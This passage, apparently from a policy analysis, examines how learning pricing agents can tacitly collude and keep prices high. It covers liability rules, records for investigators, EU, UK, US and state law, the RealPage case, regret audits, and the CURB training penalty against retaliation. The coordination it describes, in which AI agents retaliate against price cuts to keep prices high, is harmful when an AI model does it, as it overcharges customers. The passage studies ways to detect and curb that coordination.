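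Lloyd Shapley published a method in 1953 that makes the shares add up, and *It Pays to Brag?* (2026) cites later versions for dividing credit among learning agents. The method starts with three benchmarks and puts the original programs back one at a time. Each shop's share is the overcharge that its program adds, averaged over all six possible orders. A's program adds 13.47 if it is restored first, 25.50 if second and 36 if last, so A's share is about 25. B and C get about 5.50 each. If all three had followed the unforgiving rule, replacing any one of them would have brought every price down to 4, and each share would be 12.

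This method requires working copies of all the programs, and the number of combinations to run grows from eight with three sellers to 1,024 with ten. The shares also depend on the benchmark and the starting prices, and they measure contribution, not fault. A has the largest share, but it only charged a fixed price and never reacted to anyone, which a shop may lawfully do.

The seller that does most to keep prices high may not gain most from them. Lee measured customers' gains on a scale where 0 is the monopoly outcome and 1 is the competitive one. Markets with four DeepSeek sellers scored 0.76, but those with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers scored 0.32. The Gemini sellers had kept prices up, but the DeepSeek sellers gained more. Lee concludes that someone looking for the price leader would find the firm that gained least, and someone looking for the biggest gainer would find a firm that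 never raised its price.

Cartel law usually avoids this problem. Under the EU's 2014 damages directive, victims can generally claim their full loss from any cartel member, which can then seek contributions from the others according to their relative responsibility. But this rule applies only once somebody has proved an infringement.

### The case for and against strict liability

Strict liability would make an operator pay for the harm its agent causes, whatever the operator knew. The operator collects the extra profit and can change the agent or switch it off. A rule that required actual knowledge would also reward operators for not checking what their agents do.

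In the three-shop example, B charges 4.50 when it uses the competitive benchmark against two rivals charging 6. Its customers pay 0.50 above the competitive price, although B is competing as hard as its own interest allows. A rule based only on the overcharge would make B pay for its rivals' conduct. Exempting sellers that best-respond would avoid this, but the court would then have to estimate demand and costs.

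An operator also controls only its own agent. Reid and colleagues point out that interactions between agents can produce failures beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. The CMA notes that pricing software can lower costs and barriers to entry. A small firm that can't judge its legal risk might do without the software. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* cites warnings by Petit and Schwalbe that algorithmic collusion requires more restrictive conditions than popular discussion suggests. If such collusion is rare, false alarms could make up a large share of the cases.

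A duty of reasonable care seems easier to defend. A firm would be liable if it did nothing about a problem that ordinary testing and monitoring would have revealed. The CMA already advises businesses to test their agents, monitor them and correct problems quickly, but under consumer law. Competition law would need a new rule, because carelessness doesn't turn independent pricing into an agreement.

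### Which records would help

Whatever the standard, an investigator needs records from several companies:

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prompts and objectives | operator | what the firm asked for, and what it changed after prices rose |
| Training settings and test reports | developer or supplier | which designs it compared, and how they behaved against copies |
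| Model versions | supplier | whether rivals were running the same model at the same time |
| Decision logs | operator or supplier | what data the agent used for each price, and who overrode it |
| Pairing rules and experiments | platform | which sellers met, and what the platform learned from changing this |
| Warnings and replies | any of them | when the company learned of a problem, and what it did next |

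Outsiders will see few of these records. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's advice to "not disclose publicly any information about pricing algorithms or pricing tools". Prompers and colleagues advise firms to keep audit logs and risk assessments. A firm can do both, but then only an authority that can demand documents will find the evidence.

Warnings are especially useful because their dates show when an operator was told of a problem. Suppose a supplier finds in June that its agents keep prices high when they face copies of themselves, and emails all its customers. An operator that carries on as before can no longer plead ignorance. But if the email also tells each customer that its rivals use the same model, it creates some of the same shared knowledge as the letter addressed to eight distributors in *Interstate Circuit*. A court would probably treat the email differently, because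 it warns customers about a fault, whereas the letter invited the distributors to join a plan. The supplier could reduce the risk by correcting the model before sending the email.

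## Can harmful coordination be stopped without proving an agreement?

Some competition authorities can already act against coordination without proving that the sellers agreed to it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can open a market investigation, which examines a whole market instead of accusing particular firms. The CMA says such an investigation may let it remedy coordination without establishing that the businesses reached any common understanding. It has to show that some feature of the market harms competition, and it can then order changes.

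In 2014, the Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, acted against coordination in the cement market without needing to find an agreement. After a two-year investigation, it concluded that the largest producers were coordinating. It ordered one of them to sell a cement plant, restricted the general letters in which producers announced price increases, and delayed the publication of sales data.

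A market investigation could cover separately trained pricing agents, whether or not they punish price cuts, because the regulator has to establish only that competition is suffering. But it can't impose fines for past conduct or compensate customers, and it can take two years, while a firm can retrain its software in a week. A firm may also have to sell a plant or change its software even if it has broken no rule.

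### Dominance and unfair competition

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids firms to abuse a dominant position, which several firms can hold together. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, tacit coordination can be enough to create such a joint position. The firms must be able to reach a common way of coordinating, notice when one of them deviates, and expect deviating to be unprofitable. Competitors and customers must also be too weak to disrupt the coordination.

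A credible deterrent is enough, so the authority doesn't have to prove that anyone threatened or carried out retaliation. The prospect of a return to normal competition may be such a deterrent. Two shops that both follow the unforgiving rule would be a good example, and a forced-deviation test could supply the evidence.

The Commission expects that algorithms may lead to more findings of this kind by helping firms watch each other in otherwise opaque markets. It adds that programs supplied by a platform or another third party may help even dissimilar firms coordinate. The law firm White & Case, in *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, notes that this part is longer in the final version than in the draft. The point about watching rivals applies to separately trained agents as much as to shared software.

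Holding a dominant position is lawful, however, so the authority must also prove an abuse. The guidelines cover conduct that shuts out competitors, such as a joint price war against a newcomer. A high price alone would count as an abuse only if it exploited customers, and to prove that, the authority must compare the price with costs and show that it is unfair. In 2021 the Commission ended an excessive-pricing case when the drug company Aspen agreed to cut the prices of six cancer medicines by 73% on average. The two shops charging 6 would need to cut theirs by only a third, so they are a much less obvious case.

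The Commission acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination. The article probably wouldn't apply to agents that can't see their rivals' prices, because they can't monitor or deter each other.

The closest American tool is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and doesn't always require an agreement. The FTC used it against four makers of a petrol additive, whose practices included announcing price increases well in advance and promising customers that nobody else would get a lower price. A federal appeals court overturned the FTC's order in 1984. It held that, without an agreement, the FTC must show some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason.

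In a 2022 policy statement, the FTC took a broader view of its power, saying it covers practices that facilitate tacit coordination, but a policy statement can't overrule a court. A firm that uses a learning agent can nearly always give a business reason for buying it. It may have more trouble justifying a particular setting, for instance if its own tests showed that the setting raised profits only by making the agent overreact to price cuts. Section 5 could therefore apply to some firms whose agents were trained separately, though it would be hard to use against a firm that had run no such tests.

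### Laws on pricing software

California's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025), in force since January 2026, changed the state's antitrust law to address pricing software. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else into adopting the recommended price.

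The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the bill's official analysis, describes the problem as tacit collusion through shared algorithms. According to the analysis, public data count as competitors' data, and firms' own proprietary tools are unaffected. So the law doesn't apply to Harrington's two bookshops if each has its own program. Even if they had bought the same one, somebody would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. An earlier draft would have banned algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but legislators dropped that ban, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025).

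The bigger change may be procedural. Plaintiffs in California no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action, so more cases should last long enough for plaintiffs to see the defendants' documents. In *AB 325 and SB 763*, Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith say the bill prohibits the same conduct as before but lowers the pleading standard.

The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp thinks the coercion rule would have changed the result in the Las Vegas hotel case. That seems doubtful, because the hotels could override the software, so the rule would have mattered only if a court treated the obstacles to overriding it as coercion. An early test may be a proposed class action that, according to Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*, accuses several fuel retailers of handing confidential data and pricing decisions to one supplier, Kalibrate.

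The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill would cover ordinary price comparison and dynamic pricing. Part of its objection was to the "nonpublic competitor data" wording, which legislators had already removed. The enacted text is narrow, so it forbids little ordinary competition but also fails to cover most tacit coordination.

New York went further, but only for rented homes. Its law of October 2025 bans software that recommends rents, lease renewal terms or occupancy levels, according to Newsday. CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge* describes the law more narrowly, as a ban on pooling landlords' data of any type to set prices. A landlord whose agent learns only from that landlord's lettings isn't pooling data, but the case is harder if the agent also reads rivals' advertised rents.

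The software company RealPage sued before the law took effect in December 2025. It argues that the ban restricts lawful advice and so violates the constitutional right to free speech (Foley & Lardner, *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules*, 2025). By the end of September 2026, a federal judge had granted a preliminary injunction, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to win its speech claim (Law360, *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). The injunction covers only part of the law (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). In October the state asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request.

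The free-speech argument looks weaker for an agent that posts prices itself, because it doesn't advise anyone. If courts accept that distinction, states could more easily regulate autonomous agents than software that recommends prices to a person.

RealPage's settlement with the US Justice Department, announced in November 2025, restricts the company's use of nonpublic data. Its software may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, and any nonpublic data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old. A model can still learn from year-old records how tenants respond to rents, but not which building has empty flats this week. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a monitor.

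A separately trained agent that used only its own landlord's records and public listings could comply with all of the RealPage settlement's restrictions on data. Sivachandran and Paleja introduce the case as one in which pricing systems learned to act like a cartel, but the government's complaint was about landlords sharing information, and the settlement therefore addresses that sharing rather than learned coordination.

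In July 2026 the Justice Department obtained a similar decree against the property manager Willow Bridge. Hovenkamp notes that this decree also restricts exchanges of pricing information between landlords. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that five attorneys general can still seek fines and injunctions against RealPage and landlords, but that private settlements bar their claims on behalf of residents.

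### Forbidding certain pricing rules

Harrington proposes banning some pricing rules outright, so that a court would examine the pricing program instead of looking for an agreement. To choose which rules to ban, researchers would simulate markets in which learning sellers sometimes collude and sometimes compete. They would look for properties that the pricing rules have when sellers collude but not when they compete, then test whether banning rules with those properties lowers prices without preventing efficient pricing.

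An obvious option is to ban pricing rules that answer a rival's price cut with a larger cut than a best-responding shop would make, but this could forbid ordinary competition. Suppose a shop in the toy market charges 6 by mistake and notices only when its rival cuts from 6 to 5. It then lowers its price to 4.25, the best response. Its customers gain, but its cut of 1.75 is seven times the cut of a shop that had been best-responding all along. The ban would also miss agents that keep prices high without reacting to anyone.

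*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* lists several ways to enforce such rules. A seller could submit a machine-checkable proof that its program lacks the forbidden property, or run the program through a standard set of tests. Chassang and Ortner proposed in 2023 that sellers attach a "pricing wrapper", a second program that monitors the pricing algorithm and ensures that the two together have low regret.

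The same paper prefers a duty to pass the regret audit, which compares what a seller earned with what it could have earned at other prices. The audit covers what a seller's program did in a particular period, so the seller wouldn't be liable merely because the program might have colluded in another market. The paper argues that the duty is fair because sellers can choose algorithms that pass.

This duty would also catch sellers that overcharge by mistake. But it would forbid conduct that is lawful today, such as a seller keeping its price high because it expects its rival to match a cut. Breyer objected that no court could enforce such an order. The audit partly meets this objection because it uses sales records instead of a judge's guess about demand. It still needs very large amounts of data and a good estimate of costs, so it would be a poor duty to impose on every firm with a pricing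 agent.

### Training agents not to retaliate

An authority could instead require developers to change how agents learn. Sivachandran and Paleja call their method CURB, short for "Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection". During training, each agent receives

profit − λ × (total variation distance)

The distance measures how differently the agent behaves after a rival's price cut and after cooperation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 7.2 and both shops in the two-price market follow the unforgiving rule, which has a distance of 1. Each shop's reward for staying at 6 falls from 36 to 28.8 a day. A shop that charges 6 whatever its rival does avoids the penalty and gets the full 36.

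But if both shops learn to do that, customers still pay 6. Either shop could now cut its price without its rival reacting, but it may never discover this. CURB therefore also gives the agents five invented experiences every 100 rounds, in which an agent undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't react. In the toy market, such an experience would credit the agent with 40 for cutting its price to 4.

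Sivachandran and Paleja tested the method on Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market, with 20 runs for each setting. Without the method, the profit index averaged 0.88. With the penalty λ set at 0.2 times the monopoly profit, the index fell to 0.003. Used alone, the penalty reduced the index only partly, and the invented experiences hardly changed it. Markets with three sellers required a stronger penalty of 0.5. The method also worked in a market where sellers chose quantities, and it substantially reduced collusion between agents that used neural networks.

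The mathematical guarantee is narrower, covering only two players and strategies that rely on punishment. It also requires λ to exceed a threshold, which is about 64 in the two-price market, compared with a monopoly profit of 36. By the paper's formula, the threshold is always at least the gap between the highest and lowest possible profits. In the main pricing experiment that gap is about one monopoly profit, so the theorem doesn't apply to the penalties of 0.2 and 0.5, even though they worked in the simulations.

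The invented experiences are also a problem outside a simulation, because the experimenters calculated the profit in each one from the true demand formula, which a firm would have to estimate. A firm with a good estimate could let its agent calculate the profit from every price it hadn't charged. In Asker, Fershtman and Pakes' simulations, this was enough to make prices competitive.

The penalty could also discourage ordinary competition, because a shop that only best-responds can have as large a distance as one that punishes. The main pricing experiments kept costs and demand fixed, so they can't show how much a penalised agent would lose by responding too little to changes in its market. Since CURB lowers profits, few firms would adopt it unless a law required them to.

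### Changing the marketplace

A platform can make price cuts more attractive to sellers without changing their programs. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied rules that steer customers towards sellers with low prices. Under the simplest rule, the platform shows only the cheapest offers. A second version also uses past prices, so a seller that has cut its price keeps a good position for longer.

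The toy market shows why the past can matter. If the platform displays only one shop, that shop sells 18 − 1.5p units at price p, which follows from the usual demand formula when the other shop sells nothing. It earns 54 a day at a price of 6 and 48 at a price of 4. When prices are equal, the platform picks a shop at random, so each earns half as much on average. The table gives the value of all future profits when the rival follows the unforgiving rule.

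| Platform's rule | Keep charging 6 | Cut to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Show both shops | 720 | 648 |
| Show only the cheaper shop | 540 | 504 |
| Show the shop that cut first, as long as it stays at 4 | 540 | 960 |

Showing only the cheaper shop doesn't break the cartel here, because the rival matches the cut the next day and the two shops share the customers again. The cut would be profitable if the shop that cut first kept its position for three days.

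Johnson and colleagues' simulations with Q-learners also suggest that steering can help customers, but may require rules that depend on past prices and don't treat sellers equally. Sivachandran and Paleja trained sellers under the simple rule and under the version that used past prices, then tested them with the rule switched off. The index was 0.07 for sellers trained under the simple rule and 0.04 for the others. This test measures whether competitive habits outlast the rule, not how well the rule works while the platform applies it. Under the simple rule, the two sellers' average prices also ended up far apart, at 1.45 and 1.72.

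Hiding a shop also gives customers less choice. In the toy market, their total gain from buying (what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay) is 36 a day when both shops charge 6. It rises to 48 when the platform shows only one shop, charging 4, but it would be 64 if both shops were visible at that price. A platform that takes a percentage of sales might not want the rule, since total sales fall from 72 to 48 a day. An authority might therefore have to impose the rule, and would then be deciding which sellers customers see.

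Steering, which increases the reward for undercutting, doesn't depend on why prices are high. It should weaken a threat of punishment and help an agent that has never discovered that undercutting pays. Rematching sellers is less reliable. In Arslan and colleagues' long runs, it kept prices close to competitive levels only when agents couldn't see their rivals' prices.

Making prices harder to observe has a weaker effect. According to Sivachandran and Paleja, Calvano and colleagues found in 2021 that imperfect monitoring modestly weakens collusion between Q-learners but doesn't eliminate it. A shop can't easily hide its prices from rivals while showing them to customers. The British cement remedy avoided this problem by restricting general announcements and market data while still letting each buyer get a quote.

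Slower price changes give a seller more time to profit from a cut before its rivals react. In the two-price market, though, both shops would have to hold each price for at least 14 days to make a cut profitable against the unforgiving rule. A shorter delay could still help where one shop's software reacts faster than the other's, as in Brown and MacKay's model. If both shops could change their prices only at the same fixed times, the faster shop would lose its advantage.

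The effect of such a rule depends on its details. Since April 2026, German petrol stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. Margins rose after the rule took effect, possibly because a station that cuts its price must now wait until the next noon to raise it again, which makes cutting riskier.

### Leaving roads and radio channels alone

Competition law mostly doesn't apply to drivers and radios, since they don't sell anything to each other's customers. But California's definition of a commercial term includes availability and level of service, so a program that divides channels between competing phone companies might count as a common pricing algorithm. Even then, the companies would be liable only if they used it for an unlawful restraint or if somebody coerced them.

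The technical remedies could do more damage if a regulator applied them to learning agents in general. On the Braess network, requiring drivers to keep regret low would push all hundred of them onto the link and make every trip slower.

Radios in Musical Chairs would pass a regret audit once they had settled on channels, because moving to another radio's channel would only cause a collision. But a ban on reacting to others would stop them from settling, since each radio has to move when it collides. A penalty on retaliation would also weaken the threat that keeps a selfish radio from cheating.

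Sivachandran and Paleja partly allow for this. They call coordination collusive only if it leaves a third party worse off than the competitive equilibrium would, and a designer can choose which actions CURB treats as a departure from cooperation. The designer then has to know in advance who would be harmed. This is easy for two shops and their customers, but harder for a team of agents that saves credits on a shared service while its members also compete for the same clients.
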